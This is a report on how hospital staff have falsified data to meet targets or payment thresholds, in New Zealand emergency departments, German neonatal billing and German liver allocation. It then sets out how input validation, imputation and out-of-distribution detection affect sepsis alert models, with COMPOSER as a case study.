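In 2009 the New Zealand government told hospitals to admit, discharge or transfer 95 percent of emergency patients within six hours. The Ministry of Health publicised each health board's results, and the minister put informal pressure on chief executives whose boards fell short. The hospitals' own staff recorded the arrival and departure times on which the target depended.

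Tenbensel, Jones and colleagues (2019), in *Gaming New Zealand's Emergency Department Target*, studied four hospitals that handled more than a quarter of the country's emergency visits. The interviewer did not ask about gaming in any of her 68 interviews, yet staff at all four hospitals described "clock-stopping", or taking patients off the department's screen before they had left. One participant said charge nurses did this as patients approached six hours, and found it "quite unsafe". Another objected that staff needed to know who was in the department.

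The interviews show that staff entered false departure times, but not how often. Tenbensel and colleagues looked for signs of the practice in recorded lengths of stay from 2007 to 2012.

The study first examined stays of 360 to 369 minutes. Of these, only stays of exactly 360 minutes meet a six-hour target, and by chance they should make up about 10 percent. *Games People Play* (Lines, 2020), a commentary on the study, reports that the actual share ranged from 11 to 38 percent. People's tendency to favour round numbers could also produce an excess at 360 minutes, but at three of the four hospitals the excess appeared only after the national target was introduced. It appeared earlier at the fourth, which had introduced its own six-hour target in 2008.

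The researchers also measured the spike in departures just before the deadline. If 9 percent of admitted patients leave in the last 15 minutes before six hours, 4 percent in the 15 minutes before that and 2 percent in the 15 minutes after the deadline, the spike is 9 − (4 + 2)/2, or 6 percentage points. This is weaker evidence of false times, because staff may really have moved patients at the last moment. Staff often moved patients to a short-stay unit, where the target no longer applied.

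| Hospital | Met the target, April–June 2009 | Met the target, October–December 2012 | Spike in 2012 (percentage points) | Excess at 360 minutes, 2011–2012 (researchers' rating) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.7% | 94.9% | Over 8 | Very high |
| 2 | 78.7% | 96.2% | About 4 | Moderate |
| 3 | 62.6% | 84.8% | About 4 | Moderate |
| 4 | 55.5% | 97.8% | About 4 | Very high |

Hospital 4 also improved its figures without recording false times. In 2012, 24 percent of its emergency patients had a recorded stay of less than 15 minutes. The hospital was sending patients referred by their family doctors straight to the short-stay unit but still counting them as emergency visits. For example, if 5 of 76 other patients stay too long, 93.4 percent meet the target. Adding 24 patients sent straight to the short-stay unit raises the figure to 95 percent.

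The two hospitals with the most gaming had little else in common. At Hospital 1, the chief executive put direct pressure on emergency staff, who had few beds to move patients to. Hospital 4 spent five times as much per visit on meeting the target, opened a larger department and involved the whole organisation. Tenbensel and colleagues conclude that senior managers' strategies mattered more than the motives of frontline staff. At Hospital 3, where managers applied less pressure, some clinicians refused to falsify times and the hospital missed the target.

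Gaming increased over the years, but most of the real improvement for patients came in the first 18 months. The researchers blame the lack of independent audit, which let staff enter false times and hospitals change the figures before submitting them. They recommend outside verification, or at least routine monitoring for spikes. Public reporting of the target stopped in 2017 after a change of government, but the researchers do not attribute this to gaming.

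### A few grams off a birth weight

Since 2003, German hospitals have received a fixed payment for each newborn's care. The payment depends partly on birth weight and jumps at eight thresholds. In 2010, a hospital received about €13,500 more for a baby recorded at 1,490 g than for one recorded at 1,510 g, although the two cost nearly the same to treat. Nobody can check the recorded weight by weighing the baby later, because newborns lose about a tenth of their weight in the first few days.

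*What explains DRG upcoding in neonatology?* (Jürges and Köberlein, 2015) analysed German birth records from 1996 to 2010. (A DRG is a payment category, and upcoding means placing a patient in one that pays more.) In 2008, hospitals recorded 742 babies at 1,480 to 1,499 g, but only 65 at 1,500 to 1,519 g. Using the bunching method, the researchers estimated that hospitals had shifted 12,133 babies below a payment threshold between 2003 and 2010, and were overpaid by about €114 million as a result. The estimate falls to 6,970 babies if only weights within 10 g below each threshold are counted, and rises to 15,086 for weights within 50 g, partly because staff round weights to multiples of 50 g.

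Several comparisons link the pile-ups to payment:

- **Timing.** Most of the pile-ups emerged after the new payments began. Smaller ones already existed below 1,000 and 1,500 g, perhaps because a hospital looked better if it reported more very small babies or a higher survival rate among them.
- **Other weights.** At 700, 1,100, 1,300 and 1,700 g, where payment does not change, the distribution stayed the same.
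- **Stillborn babies.** Their weight does not affect payment, and the new system had no visible effect on it.
- **Type of hospital.** The estimated share of shifted babies was 25 percentage points higher when a specialist in newborn care was present before the birth. Specialist centres treat these babies and receive the money, whereas an ordinary maternity clinic transfers them.

The link between shifting and the size of the gain is weaker. Jürges and Köberlein gave more weight to thresholds with more births and found that each extra €1,000 at stake was associated with a rise of 3.9 percentage points in the share of babies shifted. But this came mainly from differences between thresholds, and 1,000 and 1,500 g are also easy to remember as the medical limits for "extremely low" and "very low" birth weight. The share of babies shifted changed little when the payment gap at a given threshold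 changed from year to year.

Staff also seem to have chosen which babies' weights to falsify. They were less likely to falsify the weights of babies with a poor chance of survival, for whom the hospital would probably receive only a small flat payment. Among babies of similar weight, they more often falsified the weights of those born earlier in pregnancy, who usually need longer and more expensive care. A hospital interested only in money would have had no reason to favour these babies, since the extra payment is the same and it must treat the baby anyway. Jürges and Köberlein suggest that staff found it easier to cheat when the false weight brought the payment closer to the expected cost.

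The extra money went to hospitals, not directly to the midwife or doctor who weighed the baby. The babies were probably no worse off, because Reif, Wichert and Wuppermann found that a recorded weight below a payment threshold did not affect the amount or quality of care. The evidence of false weights is very strong for births as a whole, but it cannot show that any particular baby's weight is false.

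Jürges and Köberlein considered replacing the steps with a payment that changes smoothly with weight. This would remove the large reward for recording a weight 10 g lower, but leave a small reward for any understatement at any weight. In 2010, the last year they studied, hospitals were still shifting about 2,000 babies a year into better-paid weight brackets.

### Dialysis that never happened

Eurotransplant allocates donated organs in eight countries, including Germany. It ranked liver patients by their MELD score, except for the most urgent cases and patients who needed several organs. The score uses three blood values to estimate the risk of death within three months. A score of 6 meant a risk of 1 percent, and the maximum of 40 meant 98 percent.

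The judgment of Germany's Federal Court of Justice, BGH (2017), explains how a false report could raise the score. One of the score's three values is creatinine, which dialysis removes from the blood. The score therefore used the maximum creatinine value of 4.0 mg/dL for any patient who had received dialysis twice in the week before the test, whatever the laboratory had measured. A doctor could obtain this maximum value by reporting two dialysis sessions that had never happened, without altering a blood result.

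An anonymous call to Germany's organ donation foundation led to an audit of the university hospital in Göttingen. Rehsmann (2023), in *A revealing scandal*, reports that 75 percent of the cases examined there involved falsified records. New Matilda's *German Organ Racket Busted* says that investigators recognised the scale of the problem when they saw that many patients who supposedly had kidney trouble had normal levels of urea, a waste product that the kidneys remove.

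Auditors then examined every transplant programme in the country. They found signs of systematic and deliberate misstatements at centres in Göttingen, Leipzig, Munich and Münster, according to DRZE's *Inspections in German Transplantation Centers*. At one of the other centres, 32 percent of the cases examined involved manipulation, but this figure does not represent all German liver transplants.

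Prosecutors alleged that Göttingen's former head of transplant surgery had changed data in the files of at least 25 patients, according to The Independent's *Doctor in court over organ donor fraud scandal*. They charged him with 11 counts of attempted manslaughter, arguing that he had endangered other patients' lives by moving his own patients up the transplant list. They also charged him with three counts of bodily harm resulting in death, over transplants they considered medically unjustified.

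The court in Göttingen acquitted him of all charges in May 2015, and the Federal Court upheld the verdict in June 2017. The judges still accepted as proven that he had arranged for false reports of dialysis in six of the eight cases that prosecutors took to appeal. Someone had also sent false data in the other two, but the trial court could not establish that he had ordered or approved it.

The attempted manslaughter charges failed mainly because the court could not prove that he intended to harm anyone. He knew that a patient might die if the liver went to one of his own patients instead, but trusted that this patient would receive another suitable offer in time. The trial court found this credible because patients near the top of the list usually received more offers than they needed. Falsifying the data was not itself a crime then.

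His motive also remained unclear. The Local's *Doctor acquitted in organ donation scandal* (2015) reported that prosecutors alleged he had acted for money, but the trial court found no sign of improper payments from patients or anyone else. The court also did not establish that a wish to enhance his reputation had been decisive. The director of another of the clinics told Rehsmann that surgeons gained recognition for the number of transplants they performed, and that vanity had played a large part in the manipulation. The patients who moved up the list clearly gained, at the expense of those they overtook.

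In 2013, Germany made it a criminal offence to falsify records for organ allocation. A committee that includes doctors not involved in the patient's care now decides who joins the waiting list, which one doctor could previously decide alone. Doctors can still influence the score without falsifying records. Specialists told Rehsmann that delaying treatment for kidney failure may improve a patient's chance of getting a liver, because failing kidneys raise the score.

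### How far the comparison with sepsis alerts goes

A pile-up beside a threshold is strong evidence of false entries only if staff cannot easily change what they are measuring. Liaqat, Gallier and colleagues (2021), in *Examining organisational responses to performance-based financial incentive systems*, studied English hospital trusts that received money for vaccinating enough staff against flu. The target went from 75 percent to 70, back to 75 and then to 80, and each year an unusual number of trusts finished just above it. The target clearly caused the pile-up, but a trust that is slightly short can vaccinate a few more people, whereas a midwife cannot honestly make a baby 20 g lighter. Among the inputs to a sepsis alert, a pile-up in breathing rates would be stronger evidence of false entries than one in oxygen saturation, because a nurse can give oxygen but has few quick ways to slow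 a patient's breathing.

A hospital could gain thousands of euros by falsifying a birth weight, and a false dialysis report could get a patient a liver transplant. Avoiding a sepsis alert mostly saves staff time and an awkward phone call. The New Zealand case has the most similar incentives, because frontline staff there falsified times under pressure from managers. A hospital that ranks its wards by how quickly they respond to alerts could create similar pressure. In the United States, Medicare's payments for coding sepsis add a financial incentive.

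The cases also differ in who is harmed. The false birth weights cost insurers money, and the false dialysis reports endangered patients whom the surgeon was not treating. A nurse who hides a fast breathing rate endangers her own patient. The false dialysis reports are more like a nurse exaggerating the rate to get her patient seen.

Staff must also know which entry matters. The German birth weights show little sign of manipulation at 875 g, which Jürges and Köberlein suggest is the hardest threshold to remember. Many of the Penn State trainees likewise did not know how to suppress their hospital's sepsis alert.

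These cases show that clinicians can falsify patient data, sometimes for years and in several hospitals at once, but the cases cannot be used to estimate how often this happens with sepsis alerts. Even for birth weights, the rate depends on which babies are counted. The 12,133 babies whose recorded weights were shifted made up about 0.2 percent of all German births from 2003 to 2010, but hospitals shifted the weights of an estimated 60 to 80 percent of babies just above 1,000, 1,250 and 1,500 g.

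## Checking values when they are entered

A mismatch between entries helped expose the false dialysis reports in Germany. Hospital software can check for such mismatches as soon as someone enters a value, before a sepsis alert uses it. This input validation catches many mistakes, but it catches a strategic entry only if the false value looks wrong, and someone who wants to silence an alert will usually enter a normal value.

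### What counts as a fault

*A Harmonized Data Quality Assessment Terminology and Framework* (Kahn et al., 2016) gives researchers who reuse hospital records a standard vocabulary for checking them. It divides data quality into conformance, completeness and plausibility. A value conforms if it has the required form, such as a number in a temperature field. Data are complete if the expected values are present, and plausible if they are believable. The framework also separates verification, which tests data against the organisation's own data, from validation, which tests them against an accepted outside standard. Most of what programmers call input validation is verification in this sense, because the software has no second measurement of the patient to compare with the first.

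Callahan, Bauck and colleagues (2017) used this vocabulary to sort 11,026 checks in *A Comparison of Data Quality Assessment Checks in Six Data Sharing Networks*. About half tested plausibility and 13 percent tested completeness, both without reference to time, while 18 percent tested the form of a value. This mix suits research on old records better than live alerts, which cannot use a correct reading until it arrives. *Reusing routine electronic health record data for nationwide COVID-19 surveillance* describes a nursing home project that had to add timeliness to the framework as a separate category.

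Three hypothetical entries show what the checks can do. In the first, a nurse types a temperature of 98.6 °F as 986. In the second, two colleagues enter the same set of vital signs. In the third, a nurse counts 22 breaths a minute and records 20.

| Check | 986 | Set entered twice | 20 instead of 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type and unit | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Possible range | Fails | Passes | Passes |
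| Change since the last reading | – | Passes | Passes |
| Consistency with other entries | – | Fails | Passes |
| Age and delay | – | – | Passes |
| Source | – | – | Passes |
| Missing values | – | – | Passes |

### Form, range and change

A type check rejects letters in a number field. Unit errors are harder to catch, because a number in the wrong unit can still be a possible value. Suppose a patient arrives from another hospital with a lactate of 18 mg/dL, which equals about 2 mmol/L and is near the top of the normal range. If someone copies the 18 into a field for mmol/L, the patient seems close to death and meets the alert's lactate criterion. A range check would accept the entry, because a few dying patients have a lactate that high.

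Range limits have to include real extremes. People survive severe hypothermia, so a hospital might accept temperatures from 77 to 113 °F (25 to 45 °C). These limits would stop 98.6 typed as 986, but not 99.7 typed as 97.9. Without a range check, a SIRS rule would count 986 as a fever, and a model that multiplies temperature by a weight could produce an absurd score. A model built from decision trees would usually treat 986 like any other high fever, because each branch depends only on whether the value is above a cut-off.

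Comparing a reading with the previous one can catch errors that fall within the possible range. But a heart rate that jumps from 80 to 140 may be a typing error or the start of septic shock, so software that rejects sudden changes could hide the patients who most need an alert.

A study of a rule-based alert shows how unreliable a measure of change can be. In *Sepsis surveillance*, Amland, Burghart and Overhage (2019) simulated the alert on the records of 14,917 patients at eight American hospitals. All three worked for Cerner, which sold the hospitals' record system. The alert counted a fall in systolic blood pressure of more than 40 mm Hg from the first reading in the past 30 hours as a sign of organ dysfunction. This criterion accounted for more flagged patients than any other, but only 53 percent of them had a suspected infection, compared with 85 percent of those flagged for lactate.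 One likely reason is that stress had raised some patients' blood pressure when they arrived, and it later returned to normal.

Removing the criterion raised the share of flagged patients who had a suspected infection from 64 to 68 percent, but the alert then missed 13 percent of the infected patients it had previously flagged. A typing error in the first reading could cause the same kind of false alarm. If a nurse types 190 instead of 130, every later pressure below 150 counts as a large fall until the wrong baseline is more than 30 hours old.

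### Consistency with the rest of the record

Consistency checks compare fields with each other. They can catch a diastolic pressure higher than the systolic pressure, or a ward reading timed before the patient arrived on the ward. Software can also catch exact duplicates, which have the same patient, measurement time and values, and keep only one copy.

Duplicates are harder to recognise when their times differ. Suppose a nurse records a normal set of readings at 8:00 and a colleague records faster breathing at 10:00. If someone then enters the 8:00 set again with a time of noon, an alert that uses the latest value would use the old normal rate. The software could look for repeated values, but some repeats are genuine. If heart rate, systolic pressure and diastolic pressure each had a one in ten chance of matching the previous reading, all three would match in one set out of 1,000. A hospital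 that records 5,000 sets a day would have five genuine matches daily, so it should have someone review matching sets rather than delete them.

The false breathing rate of 20 does not conflict with the rest of the record. Patients often have a breathing rate of 20 along with a fast heart rate and a raised creatinine, and 20 is also believable after a previous rate of 19 or 22. Stricter limits would mostly flag honest readings. Only validation as Kahn and colleagues define it, by comparison with an independent measurement, could expose the error. Even that might miss it, because sensors and nurses often disagree by much more than two breaths a minute.

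### How old a reading is, and where it came from

The software needs the time of measurement as well as the time of entry to check a reading's age. Amland and colleagues' alert used lactate results for 12 hours after measurement, creatinine for 72 hours and everything else for 30 hours. A long limit makes more sense for creatinine, which changes slowly, than for breathing rate, which can change within minutes.

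The gap between the two times reveals late entry, but a small gap is weak evidence because a nurse's watch and the hospital's computers may differ by a few minutes. Laboratories also correct results. Amland and colleagues found several versions of the same result for some orders in their records, and had to write code to put the versions in the right sequence. They did not examine how accurately or promptly staff had recorded data at the bedside.

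A record of the source shows whether a value came directly from a device or was typed by someone. A typed heart rate is worth checking if it differs from the monitor's reading at the same moment. But staff on most wards normally type in breathing rates, so being typed does not make a rate of 20 suspicious.

An empty field can mean that the patient refused, the device failed, the entry is late or nobody thought the measurement was necessary. Software should not treat any of these as a normal result. Clifton and colleagues found that incomplete sets of vital signs were about twice as likely as complete ones to contain readings that should have triggered an alert (15.1 versus 7.6 percent). A short list of reasons beside the field would help to distinguish these cases, provided that staff can choose a reason at least as quickly as they could make up a number.

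### Stop, warn or flag

When a value fails a check, the software can refuse it, prompt the user about it, or accept it and mark it as doubtful. *Efficacy and unintended consequences of hard-stop alerts in electronic health record systems* (Powers, Shiffman and colleagues, 2018) defines a hard stop as an alert that prevents an action completely or allows it only if a third party overrides the alert. UCLA's sepsis alert for emergency nurses, which its tip sheet calls a hard stop, does not meet this definition because nurses could clear it by answering it themselves. According to *Health Information Technology in Healthcare Quality and Patient Safety*, a soft stop usually requires the user only to acknowledge the message.

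A hard stop is reasonable for an impossible value, such as a temperature of 986. It is dangerous when an unusual value may be real, because the nurse has to get past the software while the patient deteriorates. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a systematic review, mentions an alert that was almost a hard stop and caused clinically important delays in treatment.

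If a hard stop prevents nurses from saving a set of vital signs without a breathing rate, more of them may enter 18 without counting breaths, and that value passes every check. Some Australian emergency nurses have done this to complete their charts.

Warnings let the nurse continue, but she may stop reading them. The same review cites research in which clinicians overrode between 49 and 96 percent of drug safety alerts. Those alerts concerned prescriptions, not data entry, but both have a similar problem because errors are rare. Suppose staff make 10,000 entries a day, 20 of them seriously wrong, and a check flags 90 percent of the wrong entries and 2 percent of the correct ones. Staff would see 18 justified warnings and about 200 unjustified ones.

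Badly placed warnings can also encourage false entries. If a nurse has to confirm a breathing rate of 22 but can enter 20 without confirming it, recording a true 22 takes her longer. Hospitals should therefore set the values that prompt a warning well away from the thresholds that trigger the sepsis alert.

The software can flag a value silently, without interrupting anyone, by keeping the original, marking it and withholding it from the model until someone reviews it. This works well for duplicates, because one valid copy remains. But with a doubtful blood pressure, the nurse who could easily repeat the measurement may have left the bedside by the time anyone sees the flag, and the alert runs without the value until then.

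### Taking readings directly from devices

Direct device capture sends a reading from the measuring device to the record, so nobody has to copy it. Bauer, John and colleagues (2020), in *Data Entry Automation Improves Cost, Quality, Performance, and Job Satisfaction*, compared 1,933 readings on a device's screen with the values staff typed by hand. They collected the data over three weeks in 2016 on a 23-bed ward in an American hospital, where nurses often wrote readings on paper, and occasionally on their hands, before entering them into a computer.

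Nineteen percent of the pairs did not match, and the daily share ranged from 7 to 29 percent. The mismatches included typing errors, rounding, missing values, duplicates and readings in the wrong patient's record. The median delay was 5.6 minutes and the longest was 395 minutes. Two staff members had error rates of 73 and 50 percent, although the study averaged only about 30 to 40 readings per person.

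Bauer and colleagues report that automatic transfer reduced errors to zero. But they defined an error as any difference between the device's value and the value in the record, so a system that copies the device's value correctly will have almost none. If a patient moves and the device shows a wrong blood pressure, copying that value still counts as correct. One author was a vice-president of Applied Science, which developed the system jointly with the hospital's owner, though the article declares no conflicts of interest.

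*Man vs machine in emergency medicine* (Skyttberg, Chen and Koch, 2018) reports a smaller benefit at a Swedish emergency department. For each of 200 measurements, the nurse documented the result as usual while the device sent it to a copy of the record system. An observer noted the true reading. Automatic transfer reduced the average delay from 7.7 minutes to 0.6 and raised the share of measurements that reached the record from 95 to 98 percent. It did not significantly improve correctness, which was 95 percent with manual entry and 98 percent with automatic transfer.

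The two studies differ partly because Skyttberg and colleagues allowed small deviations, such as four beats a minute in heart rate, while Bauer and colleagues counted any difference. The Swedish nurses may also have taken more care while someone was watching them. The evidence that automation speeds up entry is more consistent. In *Comparison of automated and manual vital sign collection at hospital wards* (2013), a crossover study of 60 patients, readings took an average of 159 seconds to reach the record when entered automatically and 68 minutes when entered by hand.

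Capture would stop a nurse from changing a heart rate of 96 to 88 while copying it, but she could still wait until the monitor showed 88 or repeat the measurement until it did. In Bauer and colleagues' system, nurses had to accept each reading on a tablet before it entered the record, and could repeat a measurement if they thought it was wrong. Nurses need that option when a blood pressure cuff slips, but they can also use it to reject correct readings that would trigger an alert. If the system kept the rejected readings, the hospital could at least check them.

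The Swedish system captured blood pressure, temperature, oxygen saturation and heart rate. It also left out breathing rate, so a nurse could still record 22 breaths a minute as 20. Jackson and colleagues expect fully connected devices to solve many of the recording problems they found in Oxford, but only if manufacturers and hospitals make this a priority.

Devices also record false readings. A staff member in *Needs and barriers of healthcare teams to implement real-time AI*, a study of a cardiothoracic intensive care unit, said that brushing one's teeth can set off a heart monitor's alarm for ventricular tachycardia, a dangerous rhythm. Software that receives only the heart rate has no information about the brushing, which a nurse in the room can see.

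Hospitals often rely on nurses to remove such artefacts when they confirm the data. Interviews for *‘You can’t just hit a button’*, an ethnographic study of clinical information systems, suggested that the person preparing an audit removed them more often than the nurse did. This may make the audit accurate, but by then a live alert has already used the false reading.

Technical faults can create duplicate readings that software then has to remove. One of the Swedish staff said that when the automatic transfer failed, they sometimes measured twice and the record ended up with two sets of readings. Others, on wards without the system, wanted a person to check readings first, because cold hands can make an oxygen saturation reading falsely low.

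### What sepsis models do with gaps and old values

Even after every check, most of the record a sepsis model uses is empty. In a public dataset of 40,336 intensive-care patients, 71.9 percent of the hourly values were missing, and 25 of the 26 laboratory results were absent from more than 90 percent of patient-hours (Siddappa, Raju and colleagues, 2026, *Alert-List Concordance for Evaluating Imputation Strategies in ICU Sepsis Prediction*). Developers usually fill these gaps with estimates, a practice called imputation.

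The simplest ways to fill in a missing value are to repeat the patient's last value or to use the average of all patients. If a nurse counts 24 breaths a minute at 8:00 and nobody counts at noon, the noon score uses a rate of 24 under the first method and perhaps 19 under the second. Skipping a measurement can therefore keep an abnormal value in use or remove it, depending on the software. Under the first method, someone who wants to avoid an alert could record a normal rate and then delay the next count.

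Siddappa and colleagues tested ten ways of handling missing values. They trained a separate model for each, with the same settings, and compared the tenth of 12,101 test patients that each model rated most at risk. They measured agreement between two lists as the number of patients on both divided by the number on either. Repeating the last value gave an agreement of only 0.40 to 0.45 with the other methods. In a 100-bed unit with ten alerts, switching between it and another method would change about four of the ten patients flagged.

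Eight of the ten methods had AUROCs, the usual measure of accuracy, within 0.011 of each other, even though many of their lists differed substantially. Repeating the last value had the highest AUROC, 0.787 compared with 0.733 for averages, so an old value can be more useful than a typical one. But the longest gap between laboratory measurements was 326 hours, nearly 14 days, so repeated values need an age limit to prevent the model from treating old values as current.

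Other sepsis models fill gaps in ways that may not work on a live ward. *Prediction of Sepsis in the Intensive Care Unit* averaged the readings within each hour and repeated the last hourly value to fill later gaps. It filled the gap before a patient's first measurement with that measurement, which is possible only with stored records. Averaging also lets one impossible value spoil a good one, since temperatures of 98.6 and 986 average about 542. *Applying artificial neural network for early detection of sepsis* repeated the last value or, if there was none, used the average of all patients in its dataset.

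Some models estimate a missing value from the patient's other data. *Interpretable admission-stage machine learning for early Sepsis-3 identification in the emergency department* made 20 completed versions of its dataset. For most measurements, it filled each gap with a recorded value from a patient with a similar predicted result. This avoids inventing impossible numbers, though an uncorrected error such as 986 could be copied to another patient.

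A model can also use the fact that a value is missing. *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift* (2020) describes sepsis models trained on 278,947 emergency visits, of which 89 percent had no lactate result and 27 percent had no white cell count. The researchers added a marker for each missing test. They also summarised each series of readings by its minimum, maximum and median, which makes range checks more important. If a nurse types a heart rate of 88 as 188, the median may hardly change, but 188 will be the maximum until someone corrects the error.

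New patients have little earlier data from which to fill in missing values. *Early prediction of onset of sepsis in Clinical Setting* (2024) tested its model on three months of new hospital data, in which 11,479 of the 50,014 encounters had only one hour of data. Even with a separate model built for these encounters, overall performance fell by 10 percent. The paper attributes the drop to the nearly 40 percent of records that were shorter than five hours, too short for the model's measures of change over time.

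Readers often cannot tell how a published model would treat a bad value. Lee, Won and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Based Sepsis Prediction in Hospitalized Adults*, reviewed 34 studies and found that many did not fully report how they handled missing data. Another review, *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence for Sepsis Prediction in Emergency Departments*, lists outlier cleaning among the steps developers take before training. This keeps a value like 986 from distorting what the model learns, but the hospital must run the same step on live data to keep it out of a patient's score.

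No known study has measured whether input validation makes a sepsis alert more accurate. Siddappa and colleagues' comparison comes closest, but it changed only how the software filled in missing values and left recorded values unchanged. A hospital could test validation by replaying old entries in the order they arrived, once with the checks on and once with them off, and comparing the alerts. It would need the original entries as well as the final chart, because a nurse who noticed the 986 would have corrected it, perhaps after the alert had fired.

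## Detecting anomalous inputs and suspicious patterns

Range and consistency checks apply preset limits, while anomaly detection learns from stored records what is usual and flags whatever differs. When it checks one patient at a time, it can catch a corrupted record or a kind of patient absent from the model's training data, but it is unlikely to catch a breathing rate of 22 typed as 20. Across thousands of entries, it can show that some values are probably false, but not which ones.

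### Measuring how unusual a record is

A model's scores may be wrong for patients unlike those it was trained on. Out-of-distribution detection tries to identify such patients before anyone relies on their scores. A record may differ from the training data because of a typing error, a new laboratory machine, or a disease that the training data did not include, such as Covid-19 in early 2020.

Conformal prediction expresses how unusual a case is as a number. The developer stores n reference cases and chooses a measure of strangeness, such as distance from the other cases. For each new patient, the software calculates

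p = (1 + number of reference cases at least as unusual) / (n + 1).

If 3 of 99 reference cases are at least as unusual as the new one, p is (3 + 1)/(99 + 1), or 0.04. If the hospital's limit is 0.05, the model does not score this patient.

The extra 1 counts the new case itself, so p gives its rank among all 100. *Conformal prediction enables disease course prediction and allows individualized diagnostic uncertainty*, a study of multiple sclerosis, ranks cases in this way. If the new patient comes from the same population as the other 99, every rank is equally likely, and the chance of being among the four most unusual is 4 percent. A limit of 0.05 therefore rejects at most 5 percent of ordinary patients' records, even if the developer chose a bad measure of strangeness, but a bad measure also lets most of the strange records through.

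More often, developers apply the ranking to the possible answers. The software calculates one p for "sepsis" and another for "no sepsis", and keeps each answer whose p is above the limit. If it keeps both or neither, the model has no single answer. According to *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI* (2025), the answers kept include the right one with a probability that the user chooses, such as 95 percent. Choosing a higher probability means keeping more answers.

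### A sepsis model that declines to answer

COMPOSER, a sepsis model from the University of California San Diego, applies the test to the patient's record before calculating a risk. Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”*, trained and tested it on 515,720 patients from San Diego and Emory University Hospital. Every hour, the model takes in 40 clinical variables, gives less weight to older measurements and condenses the record into a shorter list of numbers. It then compares this list with two reference sets, one from patients with sepsis and one from patients without. If p is above 0.05 for either set, a neural network calculates the risk of sepsis. Otherwise the result is "indeterminate". (COMPOSER's formula omits the extra 1, which matters little when the reference sets are large.)

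| Setting | Non-septic hours declined | Septic hours declined |
|---|---|---|
| Intensive care | 24.6–27.8% | 12.4–13.9% |
| Emergency departments | 13.6–16.1% | 6.5–9.9% |

Overall, COMPOSER declined between 14 and 25 percent of hourly records, far more than the theoretical limit of 5 percent for ordinary patients. The researchers selected the reference cases partly by how complete the records were and how well the model predicted them. This probably explains the excess, because an ordinary patient with many missing results does not resemble those cases.

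In the intensive care units at Emory, which supplied no training data, COMPOSER produced 0.043 false alarms per patient-hour, compared with 0.296 for a simpler neural network. But the share of positive predictions that were correct rose only from 23.0 to 24.3 percent. If both models had caught similar numbers of septic patients, so large a drop in false alarms should have raised that share much more. Unlike COMPOSER, the simpler network also did not adjust for the age of measurements, so it is unclear from this comparison how much of the improvement came from declining to make predictions for unusual cases.

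*Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) reports what happened when two San Diego emergency departments began to use COMPOSER. The model sent nurses an average of 235 alerts a month, or 1.65 per nurse. Nurses answered more than half of the alerts by saying they would notify a doctor immediately. Of the patients with sepsis, 9.5 percent died in hospital, and the researchers estimated that 11.4 percent would have died without the alert.

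Before the alert was introduced, 10.3 percent of patients had died, so mortality fell by 0.8 percentage points. The rest of the 1.9-point difference comes from a statistical model's estimate that mortality would otherwise have risen. The study was not randomised, followed patients for only five months after the change, and found a significant fall at only one of the two hospitals. It also tested the whole system, so it cannot show whether declining unusual records saved any lives.

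*Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* (Shashikumar, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2025) describes a newer version that uses a language model to extract signs of sepsis, and of conditions that resemble it, from a patient's notes. The system uses the language model only when the risk score is uncertain, from 0.5 to 0.75. For these scores, an alert fires if severe sepsis is among the five most likely explanations and the notes suggest a bacterial infection. Above 0.75, an alert fires regardless of the notes.

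In a live test on 754 emergency visits, 58.2 percent of the new system's positive predictions were correct, compared with 25.1 percent for COMPOSER alone. Both detected 70.8 percent of cases. Two clinicians reviewed 50 of the false alarms and agreed that 31 of those patients had a suspected bacterial infection at the time, so some of the false alarms may have been useful.

The improvement gives clinicians' notes more influence over the alert. COMPOSER alone used a threshold of 0.6, so a score of 0.70 always triggered an alert. In the new system, the same score may not trigger one if the doctor's notes attribute the symptoms to something other than sepsis.

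### Why a model's confidence is a poor guide

A simpler approach would be to use the model's own uncertainty. A prediction of a 51 percent chance of death is less certain than one of 99 percent, and the model may also be less certain about strange records. Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà (2020) tested this idea in *Trust Issues* with models that predict death in intensive care, using data from MIMIC-III and from eICU, which covers many American hospitals.

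One experiment tested whether models became less certain when a single input was multiplied by 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000. Most became more certain as the error grew. A standard neural network divides patients into regions, such as "likely to die" and "likely to survive", with no outer edge. If a heart rate of 140 points towards death, a heart rate of 1,400 may lie even deeper in the same region.

Ulmer and colleagues also left whole groups of patients out of the training data, then tested the models on them. The models largely failed to detect these groups, except for newborns. When emergency admissions were left out, the models' predictions for them were clearly worse, but the models' uncertainty identified these patients barely better than chance, so a doctor would have had no warning that the predictions were poor.

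Later work found better detectors but did not solve the problem for patients who differ only slightly from those in the training data. *Unmasking the Chameleons* (Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and Ciná, 2023) compared 24 methods on eICU and MIMIC-IV. Methods that measure a record's distance from the training data did better than those that rely on confidence alone. The table gives results for an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and rebuild familiar records, so it rebuilds unfamiliar ones badly. Each figure is the autoencoder's AUROC for telling unfamiliar records from familiar ones, as a percentage, where 50 is no better than guessing.

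| Familiar patients | Unfamiliar patients | Score |
|---|---|---|
| eICU | The other database | 96.5 |
| eICU, white patients | Other ethnic groups | 55.1 |
| eICU, over 70 | Younger patients | 50.0 |
| MIMIC-IV | The other database | 99.8 |
| MIMIC-IV, heart unit | Other intensive care units | 79.4 |
| MIMIC-IV, over 70 | Younger patients | 56.8 |

A low score is not always a failure, since a 68-year-old may have much the same readings as a 72-year-old. But changing one breathing rate from 22 to 20 alters a record far less than most pairs of patients differ from each other. The results give no reason to expect these methods to detect such a change.

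Detectors also do not transfer reliably between tasks. *CURE-OOD* (2026) found that common detectors can fail when the model predicts cancer survival from CT scans. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Medical Applications* (Zadorozhny, Thoral and colleagues, 2021) proposed a series of tests for choosing a detector for a particular medical dataset, which makes more sense than adopting one that performed best in a comparison elsewhere.

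Another approach is to look for what is unusual for a particular patient. An order for antibiotics is common in a hospital but may be strange for someone with no sign of infection. Hauskrecht, Valko and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Outlier Detection for Clinical Alerting*, used the records of 4,486 heart surgery patients to find treatment decisions that departed from those in past cases. A panel of experts judged the results, and alerts for stronger anomalies were more often worthwhile. The method might pick out an odd order that raises a sepsis score, though the doctor may have had a good reason for it.

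### When the reference cases come from elsewhere

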